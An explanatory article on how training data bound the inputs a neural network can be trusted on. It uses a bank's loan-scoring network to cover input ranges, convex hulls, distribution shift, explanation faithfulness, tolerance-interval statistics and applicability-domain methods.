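# Training input ranges and where a neural network's behaviour and explanations can be trusted

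## What training data do and do not fix in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, combines them in layers by multiplying and adding, applies simple nonlinear functions to the intermediate results, and returns an output such as a price, a diagnosis or a probability for the next word of a text. Developers gather examples with known answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on those examples are close to the answers.

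A trained neural network produces an output for any list of numbers of the right length, whether or not the list resembles any training example. A network "does not fail to answer" on unfamiliar inputs, as Rocha, Dutra and colleagues put it in *Exactness at Inference* (2026), because it performs the same operation on them as on familiar ones. The confidence figure that often comes with an output is not much help in judging whether to trust it. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points to image classifiers that mislabel a picture with more than 99 percent confidence even though a person cannot tell it from one the classifiers label correctly. People who rely on a network, or on an explanation of one, therefore need another way to tell which inputs it can handle, and the obvious place to start is the training data.

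### A loan network with two inputs

Suppose a bank trains a small network to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. One input is the length of the applicant's credit history, scaled so that 0 means none and 1 means thirty years or more. The other is the share of monthly income that already goes to debts, which also lies between 0 and 1. The bank trains on past customers, since only for them does it know the outcome. Their credit histories run all the way from 0 to 1, but their debt shares stop at 0.5, because loan officers turned away everyone above that. (The picture is a cut-down version of the thirteen-input loan network with which Levey, in *Neural network having expert system functionality*, illustrated a method of explaining networks in the early 1990s.)

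The *training distribution* is the process that produced the training inputs, with its probabilities. Here it includes both who applied to the bank and which applicants the officers accepted. The *problem domain* is all the inputs that the bank wants the network to handle in use, with how often each kind occurs. A *representative training set* is one whose inputs cover the problem domain in roughly the proportions met in use. The past customers may be representative if the bank keeps the old cut-off and scores only applicants below it, but they are not if it plans to score everyone who applies, including people with a debt share of 0.8.

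The *input range* is the interval from the lowest to the highest value of one input in the training data. It is 0 to 1 for credit history and 0 to 0.5 for debt share. The *effective input range* is the part of an input's possible values over which training data support the network's response, and it can be narrower. If only ten of ten thousand customers had a debt share above 0.4, the effective input range for debt share should probably exclude values from 0.4 to 0.5.

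Unlike ranges, which treat each input separately, the *convex hull* takes the inputs together. It is the smallest convex region that contains all the training inputs, the shape a rubber band would make around the dots on a plot. Suppose the officers capped the debt share at 0.3 for newcomers and raised the cap linearly to 0.5 for people with six years of history (0.2 on the scale). An applicant with a history of 0.1 and a debt share of 0.45 would then lie inside both input ranges but outside the hull, because the cap for that history was 0.4.

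*Extrapolation* means predicting for an input outside the region the training data cover, so its meaning depends on how that region is defined. An *out-of-distribution input* is one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. The two usually coincide, but an applicant in an empty patch in the middle of the plot is out-of-distribution while still inside the hull.

### What the examples settle

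Write the network as f(x; w), where x is the input and w the weights. Training looks for weights that make the average error over the n examples small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the known answer for example i, and ℓ measures how far the output is from it. Each term in the sum belongs to one past customer, and no term involves a debt share above 0.5. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs for debt shares up to 0.5 therefore get the same score, however much their outputs differ above it. Training still affects the outputs above 0.5, because the same weights compute the outputs across the whole range. How it affects them depends on the network's design as well as on the data.

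Rocha and colleagues tested the effect of more training data in a very small case, fitting the curve x² between −3 and 3 with networks of twelve units. Each unit's output is flat up to some point and a sloping straight line after it, so the whole function consists of straight pieces joined at bends. As the training set grew from 5 to 10, 25 and then 150 evenly spaced points, the number of bends in use hardly changed (10, 10, 11 and 12), while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data mostly improved the placement of the bends. There were no training points outside the interval to guide the placement of bends there.

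This is an instance of what philosophers of science call underdetermination. Infinitely many models fit any amount of data to any given accuracy. Scorzato argues for the same point from the universal approximation theorem, which is usually cited as a reassurance about neural networks. The theorem guarantees that a large enough network can match any continuous function as closely as one likes on a bounded region. So if we add an invented record that gives an applicant with a debt share of 0.8 any repayment figure we choose, the theorem guarantees that some network fits both the past customers and that figure. Which network the bank ends up with depends on the architecture and, unless there is evidence to the contrary, on the training algorithm and the starting weights.

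*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing on held-out customers cannot always reliably pick out the right network. Suppose two processes could have generated the data, and let ε be the root-mean-square gap between them over the training region. With n examples from that region and random noise of size σ in the answers, there is at least one of the two processes that any given test using only those examples will identify correctly with probability at most Φ(√n·ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is 0.01 and the noise is 0.1, this limit is about 69 percent with 100 examples, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss, and about 98 percent with 1,600 examples. More data from inside the region therefore help, but there are always other candidate processes with a smaller gap, and these can differ by any amount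 outside the region.

The same paper describes an experiment without noise, in which two networks of identical design learned the sine function between −π and π. The first received the raw number x, and the second received the sine and cosine of x, which encode the repeating pattern. Both had an error of 0.3 percent inside the training interval, so a user could not have chosen between them by their training scores. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9 percent, while the second's was still 0.3 percent.

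### What counts as an explanation

An explanation here is an account of the network that a person can read and that matches what the network does. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define this precisely for a region of inputs. A simple model T explains a network f on a region A if its mismatch with f on A is within a small tolerance of the lowest mismatch any candidate model achieves, and its complexity (the number of rules, say) is below a threshold. For a local explanation, A is a small ball around one case, and for a global one, it is the part of the input space where people intend to use the network. Under this definition, if every candidate matches the network badly, the least bad still qualifies. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) avoids this by fixing in advance how close the explanation must come to the network's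 output.

One form of explanation is a rule, such as "if credit history is above 0.6 and debt share is below 0.3, approve". Anyone can apply it to a new applicant and check the result against the network's output. Another form is attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a single output, for example plus 0.4 for credit history and minus 0.1 for debt share. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that a list of scores does not by itself let anyone predict an output, which makes it harder to say where such an explanation is true. The scores also don't show what would happen if the applicant paid off a debt, because most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, not causes, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

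The remaining form describes a network's internal parts. For a given input, each unit or layer produces a number or list of numbers, called its *activation*. Researchers try to find the small set of parts, called a circuit, that produces a given behaviour.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes producing the same outputs as the network from following the same steps. A toy example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows that explanations can produce the same outputs through different steps. Six units each compute something from two yes-or-no inputs, and the network combines their results with "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two things is true). The other terms cancel, so the output always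 equals the second input. One unit alone reproduces that output, and so does a different pair of units, one computing the first input and the other the exclusive-or of both inputs. Both explanations match the network's output on every possible input, but they describe different steps. Numerical measures of faithfulness can also rank explanations differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three measures and proves that no two of them always give the same ranking.

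### Three regions that people confuse

The range of the training data, the region where the network is accurate, and the region where an explanation of the network is true can all differ. So the network can be wrong, or the explanation false, even for an input within the training range.

The data range depends only on the training inputs. Accuracy is how closely the network's outputs match the world. The *domain of validity* is the region of inputs where someone has shown that the network's error stays below a stated limit. Chemists call it the applicability domain, which *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage, 2024) describes more loosely as the region where predictions are expected to be reliable. An explanation is true if it describes the network correctly, even where the network's outputs are wrong.

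The accurate region can be smaller than the data range. Rocha and colleagues trained a ten-unit network on x² between −1 and 4 and found errors of up to 0.270 between the points where the network's curve crosses the true one. The whole interval is valid with an error limit of 0.3, but parts of it drop out with a limit of 0.2, even though the data are the same. Sparse or noisy data can also shrink the accurate region. The accurate region can also be larger than the data range. A network made of straight pieces that learns the absolute value of x from an interval around zero continues it outward with almost no error, because the true function is two straight lines and the data include the corner where they meet. If repayment falls in a straight line as debt rises, the bank's network might be right at 0.8, but the bank could not confirm this from its data on past customers.

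An explanation can describe a network accurately even where the network is wrong. The approval rule above, without its debt condition, might match the network perfectly at a debt share of 0.9, where nobody knows whether such borrowers repay. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes this tension, for one family of scores, as one between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data". An explanation that is true to the model may be what someone auditing the bank's decisions needs, but it can badly mislead someone who wants to learn what makes people default.

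A network can also be right on inputs where an explanation of it no longer holds, and I think this is easier to miss than the reverse. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to close nested brackets correctly, then simplified an internal part of each model, as researchers often do before interpreting it. With that part reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. Another simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training.

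An explanation can fail even for inputs very close to the data. Hadad and colleagues looked for circuits in small image networks by checking agreement at sampled inputs, then used verification software to test whether the agreement held throughout a small continuous neighbourhood. It held in 46.5 percent of cases on one set of images and 9.5 percent on another. Circuits that the software had certified during the search held in every case, but on the first set the search took about fifty minutes per circuit instead of a quarter of a second.

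### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

All of this assumes that conditions are the same in training and in use. *Distribution shift* is a difference between training and use in either the distribution of inputs or the relation between inputs and outputs. The two kinds of shift call for different responses.

If the bank opens a branch near a university, more applicants arrive with short credit histories. The inputs have changed, but a person with a given history and debt share may be as likely to repay as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If interest rates double, the applicants may look the same as before but default more often. This change in the relation between the inputs and repayment is usually called concept drift or concept shift, and inspecting the inputs will not reveal it. An applicant can be in the middle of every training range and still get a prediction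 that was right last year but is wrong now. The terminology varies. *CaDrift* (2026) calls covariate shift "virtual" concept drift and a change in the relation "real" concept drift, and gives "distributional shift" as another name for only the second.

The distinction also can't be drawn reliably where there are no training data, because telling whether the relation has changed requires comparing the old and new relations at the same inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that when new inputs fall where the training distribution puts no probability, the usual measure of that change can take any value, since the training distribution does not define the old relation there. They instead pair new inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the answers across each pair. The bank would then be comparing applicants who have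 a debt share of 0.8 with customers at 0.5 or below, which is sensible but answers a somewhat different question from whether the relation has changed at 0.8.

The regions also differ in how hard they are to find. One pass through the training file gives the range of every input. To find where the network is accurate, the bank needs fresh cases with known outcomes, and it has none for the applicants it has always turned away. Finding where an explanation holds requires only running the network, but with many inputs the number of runs can become too large to be practical. It would therefore be very useful if the training range could stand in for the other two regions. When, if ever, can the bank use the training data to determine where predictions and explanations deserve trust?

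## Checking that the training set represents the problem domain

The bank can rely on its training ranges only as far as its past customers resemble the people it will score. To check this, it needs a written description of the problem domain and some inputs from that domain to compare with the training set. If the past customers are a random sample from the domain, the bank can use a short calculation to find how rarely a new applicant will fall outside the ranges.

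### Writing down the problem domain

The description should let someone pick up any application and decide whether the bank wants the network to handle it. It names each input variable and its unit, the conditions under which people record the values, the populations that the cases come from, and the period of use. The bank then writes down the same facts about its training file. For the loan network, the two might look like this:

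| | Past customers (training) | Applicants (use) |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and units | Debt share of income before tax | Debt share of income after tax |
| Conditions | Loan officer checks pay slips | Applicant types in income online |
| Population | Accepted applicants only | Everyone who applies |
| Period | Loans made from 2018 to 2023 | Applications from 2027 on |

A difference in any of these rows can cause problems. Income after tax is lower than income before tax, so debt shares would be higher in the new applications even if nobody's finances had changed. The periods will always differ somewhat, because the bank has to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

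The bank can compare inputs without knowing who repays. If it kept rejected applicants' forms, it can take 500 recent applications, both accepted and rejected, and count how many have values outside the training ranges. It should also compare how common each kind of applicant is in the training set and in the recent applications, since a group can lie inside every range and still be much rarer in training than in use.

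*Predictive Representativity* (2025), which examines racial bias in skin-cancer detection, lists three meanings of "representative sample". Under the probabilistic view, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Others want the sample to include enough cases from every relevant subgroup, even if that takes deliberate oversampling, and some epidemiologists ask only whether the sample can answer the question at hand. The calculations below use a strict form of the probabilistic view, in which everyone has the same chance. The file of past customers doesn't meet this standard, because nobody with a debt share above 0.5 could have entered it. As *Predictive Representativity* points out, even a perfect sample of one population doesn't show how a model will perform in another.

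The chance that a record was selected is easiest to know when somebody planned the sampling. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) calls training representative when errors on held-out records can stand in for errors on the rest of the population, and proves that a suitable random design guarantees this for every learning algorithm. Without such a design, whoever checks the data would need to know the selection probabilities, which may be impossible to find out. Most training files, including the bank's, are by-products of ordinary business, so the check has to rely mainly on the comparison with recent applications.

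Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will soon require some of this checking for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness. The consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and as free of errors and as complete as possible. As far as the system's purpose requires, the data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use it. Developers must state what they assume the data measure, assess whether the data are suitable, and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. The article gives no figure for "sufficiently", so a bank cannot use it to determine how many applicants may fall outside the training ranges.

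These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay partly to technical standards being late. It adds that the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date.

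### How often a new case falls outside the ranges

Suppose now that the past customers really are a random sample. The bank has N of them, and one new applicant arrives. All N + 1 people come independently from the same distribution, and the input is continuous, so no two values are equal. Line up the N + 1 values from lowest to highest. Nothing distinguishes the new applicant from the others, so the new value is equally likely to be in any of the N + 1 positions. It lies above the old maximum only if it is in the top position and below the old minimum only if it is in the bottom one. Each has probability 1/(N + 1), and therefore

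P(new value outside the range) = 2/(N + 1)

With 1,000 past customers, the chance that a new applicant falls outside the range is about 0.2 percent, whatever the shape of the distribution. Ties can only lower this chance. Many customers may have a credit history of exactly 1, since the scale stops at thirty years, and a new applicant with a 1 is still inside the range.

Most networks have more than two inputs, and each one is another chance to fall outside. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so for d inputs

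P(new case outside at least one range) ≤ 2d/(N + 1)

For a loan network with thirteen inputs, like Levey's, and 1,000 past customers, the limit is 26/1,001, or about 2.6 percent. It holds however the inputs are related to each other. If they are all independent, the exact probability is 1 − (999/1,001)¹³, which is 2.57 percent, so the limit gives away very little. If they all rise and fall together, the probability is only 0.2 percent. To get the limit down to 1 percent, the bank would need 2,599 customers. (An applicant inside all thirteen ranges may still have an unusual combination of values, which takes a joint region such as the convex hull to detect.)

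The 2.6 percent is an average over all the training sets that the bank might have drawn. But the bank has only one, and by bad luck that one might have unusually narrow ranges. The statistician Samuel Wilks dealt with this problem in 1941 by introducing what are now called tolerance intervals. A tolerance interval comes with two percentages: the share γ of the population that it should cover, and the confidence β that it does so. If the interval runs from the lowest to the highest of N independent values, then

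β = 1 − γᴺ − N(1 − γ)γᴺ⁻¹

The formula follows from the same symmetry. The N values cut the distribution into N + 1 pieces, and the probabilities of any two pieces have the same joint distribution as those of any other two. The calculation can therefore use the two highest pieces, which lie above the second-largest value, in place of the two end pieces, which the range leaves out. Their combined probability is more than 1 − γ exactly when at most one of the N values lands in the top 1 − γ of the population. The chance that none does is γᴺ, and the chance that exactly one does is N(1 − γ)γᴺ⁻¹.

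For 95 percent confidence that the observed range covers 95 percent of cases, the formula requires 93 draws. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, which applies the method to computer simulations of industrial plants, lists further values. At the same confidence, 100 draws cover 95.3 percent of cases, and covering 99 percent takes 473. A slow simulation can take too long to run that many times, but a bank with thousands of customers already has enough records. With 1,000 customers, it can be 95 percent confident that each range, taken alone, covers at least 99.5 percent of applicants. A version of the formula for all thirteen ranges together adds up the chances of 0 to 25 draws instead of 0 and 1, because up to 26 records set the ranges. It gives 95 percent confidence that at most about 3.5 percent of applicants fall outside any of the ranges, slightly more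 than the 2.6 percent average.

### Inputs that are categories

An input such as occupation has no minimum or maximum, so the quantity to check is the share of new applicants whose occupation does not appear in the training file. Statisticians call this share the missing mass and usually estimate it with a method that goes back to the codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing in the Second World War. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) gives the estimate as the number of categories that occur exactly once, divided by the sample size N.

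The estimate works because a record removed at random from the file can stand in for a new applicant. Its occupation is missing from the remaining records exactly when that occupation occurs once in the whole file. So if 37 of 1,000 past customers have an occupation that no other customer shares, about 3.7 percent of new applicants will have an occupation that the training file lacks. The estimate doesn't identify those occupations.

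Taking out a record leaves a training set one record smaller than the real one, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) puts the excess at less than 1/N, which is negligible here. It also reports that, without some assumption about the distribution, no method can estimate the missing mass with reliably small error relative to its true size. This limit is more serious, and it matters most when the missing mass is tiny. If every occupation in the file occurs at least twice, the estimate is zero, but new occupations could still turn up.

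The bank can use the same count for combinations. Even if every occupation and every region is well represented, 210 of the 1,000 customers might each be the only one with their combination of occupation and region. In that case, about 21 percent of new applicants would have a combination that is not in the training set.

### When the training set is not a random sample

All of these results need the new applicant to come from the same distribution as the past customers. If the two distributions differ, the damage depends on how much commoner some inputs are in use than in training. Let p(x) be the training distribution's density at input x, let q(x) be the density in use, and suppose that q(x) is never more than k times p(x). For any region R of inputs, the share of cases that fall in R is then at most k times as large in use as in training:

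∫ q(x) dx ≤ k ∫ p(x) dx, with both integrals over R

Let R be the set of inputs that fall outside at least one of the thirteen ranges. Averaged over training sets, an input drawn from the training distribution falls in R with probability at most 2d/(N + 1), so an input met in use falls in R with probability at most 2dk/(N + 1). For the bank, this raises the bound from 2.6 percent to 13 percent if k is 5, and to 26 percent if k is 10.

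The full increase happens only if the inputs that are k times more common in use are also the ones outside the ranges. If the new applicants differ mainly in the middle of the ranges, very little changes. But selection often removes cases at the edges, as the loan officers' cut-off at 0.5 did. The training density is zero above that point, so no finite k exists. If 30 percent of applicants have a debt share above 0.5, 30 percent fall outside the range, and adding a million more past customers selected by the same rule would not reduce that share.

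Selection can also be gradual. McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian (2026), in *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias*, examined survival times from a Canadian study that screened older people for dementia and then followed those who had it. People who live longer with dementia are more likely to be alive at screening, so the chance of being in the study is proportional to survival time. Patients who survive for a tenth of the average time are therefore ten times more common among all dementia patients than in the sample, and k has no upper limit as survival times approach zero. McVittie and colleagues calculated how many cases are needed to be 95 percent confident that the observed range covers 80 percent of patients. The standard formula gave 22, and their corrected method gave 69. The correction is possible only because the form of the bias is known. The bank could not correct for its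 missing high-debt customers in this way, because its data contain none to give extra weight to.

Dependent records cause problems even without selection. Suppose the 1,000 records are ten monthly snapshots of each of 100 customers, whose finances hardly change from month to month. The file then contains little more information about the spread of applicants than 100 records would, and the limit for thirteen inputs is closer to 26/101, or 26 percent. N in the formulas should be the number of customers here, and in other applications it might be the number of patients, machines or wheat fields.

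The derivation assumes that the newest case is interchangeable with the older ones, which is no longer true if the data drift over time. Incomes in dollars tend to rise with inflation, so a new applicant is more likely than a past customer to have the highest income. If an input climbs steadily, every new value is outside the range, however many old values the bank has. The bank can check for drift using the 500 recent applications. If nothing has changed, the chance that the five highest incomes among all 1,500 people all belong to recent applicants is about (1/3)⁵, or 0.4 percent. Such a pattern would give the bank good reason to suspect drift or selection, although if it checks both ends of the range for all thirteen inputs, it has about a one in ten chance of finding at least one such pattern by chance.

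### What missing coverage does to the error

A network can still be accurate on cases outside its training ranges. *Radiomap Blind Prediction under Incomplete Observation* (2026) measured how much coverage affects accuracy for networks that predict maps of radio signal strength. The experiment varied which environments and radio configurations the training data included, while keeping the test set and the amount of training data fixed. The root-mean-square error was 4.69 decibels when the training data covered both the test environments and the test configurations, but never in the same pairings as the test set. It rose to 10.49 decibels when the training data covered neither. In signal power, these errors are roughly factors of three and eleven.

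Adding more data helped much less once both factors were covered. Going from 17,600 to 37,200 training examples cut the error by only another 0.24 decibels. When the training data could cover only one factor, covering the environments was better. These results come from a single dataset, and the balance will differ in others, but they suggest that the bank would gain more from a few hundred loans to people it used to refuse than from another thousand to its usual customers.

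*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) supports the same conclusion for networks that estimate quantities from images. The average distance from a test image to its closest training image had a correlation of 0.97 with the error in both experiments. Training sets spread evenly over the possible inputs gave the most stable results, probably because they left no large gaps.

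An evenly spread file is less representative than a random sample because it contains a much higher proportion of rare cases than occurs in use. A developer can get both benefits by drawing a random sample first and then adding rare cases. The additions cannot narrow the range between the minimum and maximum, so the 2d/(N + 1) limit still holds as long as N counts only the random part.

A bank that tests its network only on held-out past customers will not detect how much poor coverage lowers the network's performance, because the test customers passed through the same selection as the training ones. *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (2026) measures this effect for networks that identify crops from satellite data. Its "deployment performance gap" is the score from cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the labelled data for testing, minus the true score on a separate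 sample of the land parcels to be mapped. The bank could measure the same gap by lending to a small random sample of all applicants and waiting for the results.

### Minimum and maximum or percentiles

The calculations so far have used the lowest and highest values as the ends of the range, and these are the values most sensitive to mistakes. If a clerk types one customer's debt share as 45 instead of 0.45, the range becomes 0 to 45, and an applicant with a debt share of 0.8 is now inside it. The 2/(N + 1) result may still be correct if clerks make the same mistakes in use as they did in training. But it only means that few new values will fall outside the range, not that the training data support the network's response everywhere inside it.

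Heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, have a similar effect even when the data contain no mistakes. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* simulated 1,000 samples of 58 values each from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, as incomes often do. Theory predicts that the sample maximum will exceed the distribution's 95th percentile in about 950 of the samples, and it did so in 949. But the maximum varied from 22.6 to 132.3, while the true 95th percentile was 27.7. Two banks drawing customers from the same population could therefore report very different ranges. At the bank with the higher maximum, most of the upper part of the range might contain only one customer.

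Percentiles are steadier. If the bank reports the range from the rth lowest to the rth highest of its N values, a new value falls outside with probability 2r/(N + 1), by the same argument about positions. For 1,000 customers and thirteen inputs:

| Limits of each range | Outside one range | Outside at least one of 13 (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest value | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 5th lowest and 5th highest | 1.0% | 13.0% |
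| 10th lowest and 10th highest | 2.0% | 26.0% |

The bottom row is roughly the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile, a common choice. It ignores up to nine bad records at each end, but it could also put a quarter of ordinary applicants outside at least one range. Tolerance intervals show the same trade-off. Dropping only the lowest and highest values raises the number of draws needed for 95 percent confidence of 95 percent coverage from 93 to 153. The limits must also be recorded values, so the confidence usually exceeds its target, and *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) notes that the intervals are often wider than necessary.

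It makes sense to report percentiles as well as the minimum and maximum. Percentiles usually come closer to the effective input range, while the minimum and maximum show where the data end. A loan officer might take a second look at applicants who fall between the upper percentile and the maximum, and decline to use the network's score for those beyond the maximum. Before setting these limits, someone should check the few records at each end, since the bank should correct or delete an income with a misplaced decimal point but keep a customer whose high income is real.

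## Reading the input region off the training data

The bank cannot tell from limits on each input alone which combinations of inputs its data support. The methods below turn the training inputs into a region, or into a score for how far a new input lies from the data. A score becomes a region once the bank picks a cut-off, which it should base on measured errors. In the formulas, x₁ to x_N are the N training inputs, each a list of d numbers.

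### The box and the convex hull

The simplest region is a box, which puts the separate ranges together. A new input x is inside if, for every input j,

min xᵢⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ max xᵢⱼ, with the minimum and maximum over all training inputs i

*Obey validity limits of data-driven models through topological data analysis* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports that the vast majority of earlier engineering work used boxes. A box suits simulation data that cover every combination of values on a dense grid, but records of ordinary operation rarely fill one. The error is usually that the box accepts inputs from corners with no training data. A box with 13 inputs has 8,192 corners, far more than 1,000 customers could occupy.

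The convex hull cuts off many of these corners. A point x is inside it if x is a weighted average of training inputs:

x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1

For example, an applicant with a credit history of 0.1 and a debt share of 0.2 is the average of customers at (0, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). Finding such weights is a linear program, which means finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. This one has N unknown weights and d + 1 equations. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the point is inside the hull if the program has a solution and outside if it has none. Solving it is slower than checking a box but much faster than listing the hull's faces. With 13 inputs, the number of faces can grow as the sixth power of N.

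Courrieu proposed the hull as a neural network's domain of validity in 1994, along with a measure of how far outside it a point y lies. Pelillo (1996), in *A Relaxation Algorithm for Estimating the Domain of Validity*, gives the measure, called exteriority, as the distance to the closest point of the hull:

E(y) = min ‖Σ λᵢxᵢ − y‖, over all allowed weights

The earlier applicant has a history of 0.1 and a debt share of 0.45. If past customers reached the loan officers' caps, the closest point of the hull is (0.125, 0.425), and the applicant's exteriority is about 0.035. In Courrieu's experiments, networks made larger errors on points with higher exteriority, although low exteriority did not guarantee a correct answer.

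Pelillo contributes a way to compute exteriority. It starts with equal weights and repeatedly multiplies each by a factor that depends on the current mismatch, then rescales them to sum to 1. In a test with a square hull and a thousand random points, it took a median of 81 steps. Exteriority also identifies the corners of the hull, since a training point is a corner exactly when it lies outside the hull of the others. The bank can then discard the remaining points without changing the hull.

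The hull typically covers too much, including holes in the data, gaps between separate clusters and hollows in the outline. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues therefore treat staying inside the hull as necessary but not sufficient for a valid prediction. One mistyped record can also stretch a hull, as it can a range.

### Mahalanobis distance and leverage

Another approach measures how far an input lies from the centre of the data, counting distance in a direction as small if customers vary a lot in that direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance:

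D(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

Here m is the list of the inputs' means, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how each pair varies together.

Suppose two of the bank's inputs are income and monthly spending. The bank standardises both by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and their correlation is 0.9. The formula becomes

D² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

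An applicant at (2, 2) has high income and high spending, while one at (2, −2) has the same income but very low spending. With 1,000 customers, each input would normally range from about −3 to 3, so both applicants are well inside the box. But D is about 2.1 for the first applicant (D² = 0.8/0.19) and about 8.9 for the second (D² = 15.2/0.19). If the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, about 12 percent of customers are at least as far out as the first applicant, and fewer than one in a hundred quadrillion are as far out as the second.

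Chemists often use a closely related score from linear regression called leverage:

h(x) = 1/N + D(x)²/(N − 1)

The variance of a fitted linear model's prediction at x is the leverage h(x) times the variance of the noise in the training answers. With 1,000 customers and only these two inputs, the leverages are about 0.005 and 0.081, so the standard error of the prediction for (2, −2) is about four times that for the other point. This formula holds only if the relation is linear and the noise is equally large everywhere. For a neural network, leverage ranks inputs by how unusual they are but does not give the size of the error.

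Both scores treat the data as one elliptical cloud. If the customers are mostly students and pensioners, the centre may fall between the two groups, where there are no customers. An applicant at the centre would still get a distance of zero.

### Nearest neighbours and density

The distance from a new input to its kth nearest training input can be used without assuming that the training data has a particular shape. This distance is large in a hole or between two clusters, even at the centre of the data. With k = 1, a single mistyped record makes all inputs near it count as familiar, so a value such as 5 is safer.

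However, the distance depends on the units. If income is in dollars and debt share is a fraction, income determines almost the whole distance. Standardising the inputs fixes the units problem, but it gives irrelevant inputs as much influence as important ones. Distances also become less informative as the number of inputs grows. With 100 independent standard normal inputs, the distance between two random points averages about 14, with a standard deviation of only about 1, so near and far neighbours are hard to tell apart.

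A density estimate uses all the neighbours together. The usual kernel method places a small bell curve K of width h over each training input and averages them:

p̂(x) = (1/N) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h) / hᵈ

The region is then every point where p̂(x) exceeds some threshold. It can have holes and separate parts, but its shape depends heavily on h. A large h fills in the holes, while a small one leaves separate patches around individual customers. With 13 inputs, halving h would require about 8,192 times as many customers to keep the same number within a distance h of a given point. The region also depends on how the bank expresses its inputs. Replacing income with its logarithm changes the density by a different factor at each income, so an applicant can drop below the threshold even though the data are the same.

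### One-class classifiers and holes in the data

A one-class classifier learns only the boundary of the data, which takes fewer examples than estimating the density everywhere. The one-class support vector machine accepts x if

Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²) ≥ ρ

Training chooses ρ and the weights αᵢ, most of which are usually zero. The inputs with non-zero weights are the support vectors. A setting ν, between 0 and 1, is the maximum share of training inputs that can fall outside the boundary and the minimum share that are support vectors. So with ν at 0.05, a few bad records need not stretch the region. The other setting, γ, has much the same effect as the width of the bell curve, but a high γ corresponds to a narrow curve. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues note that choosing γ automatically is difficult.

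Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues suggest first checking whether the data have holes or separate clusters, using persistent homology. This method places a ball around every training input and grows all the balls at the same rate. As they touch, the points join into larger pieces, and some pieces may form a ring around a hole, which eventually fills in. Holes and separations that last through much of this growth are probably features of the data rather than accidents of sampling. If the check finds any, they train a one-class support vector machine; otherwise they use the convex hull. The check does not clearly distinguish a convex outline from one with indentations, so the hull can still include empty areas.

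### Cost and measured performance

For the bank's 1,000 customers and 13 inputs, the methods differ considerably in what they store and compute:

| Method | Numbers to store | Work for each new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 26 | 26 comparisons |
| Convex hull | Up to 13,000 | One linear program |
| Mahalanobis distance | 104 | About 170 multiplications |
| Nearest neighbours | 13,000 | 1,000 distances, or fewer with an index |
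| Kernel density | 13,000 | 1,000 distances |
| One-class support vector machine, ν = 0.05 | About 700 or more | 50 distances or more |

A bank needs little computation for any of this. Software that searches for the best input, such as the most profitable price, can need much more, because the region becomes part of the search. If the region is the hull, the search gains a variable for each training point.

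This kind of search is a severe test of a region because it tends to pick inputs where the model's predictions are too optimistic. In *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, Zhu and Burer (2024) ran 37,800 such experiments on seven known functions with 2 to 10 inputs, using neural networks and two kinds of tree-based model. They measured the model's prediction error at the input the search chose. For each function and each of two ways of sampling the training data, they compared the median error with that for a box.

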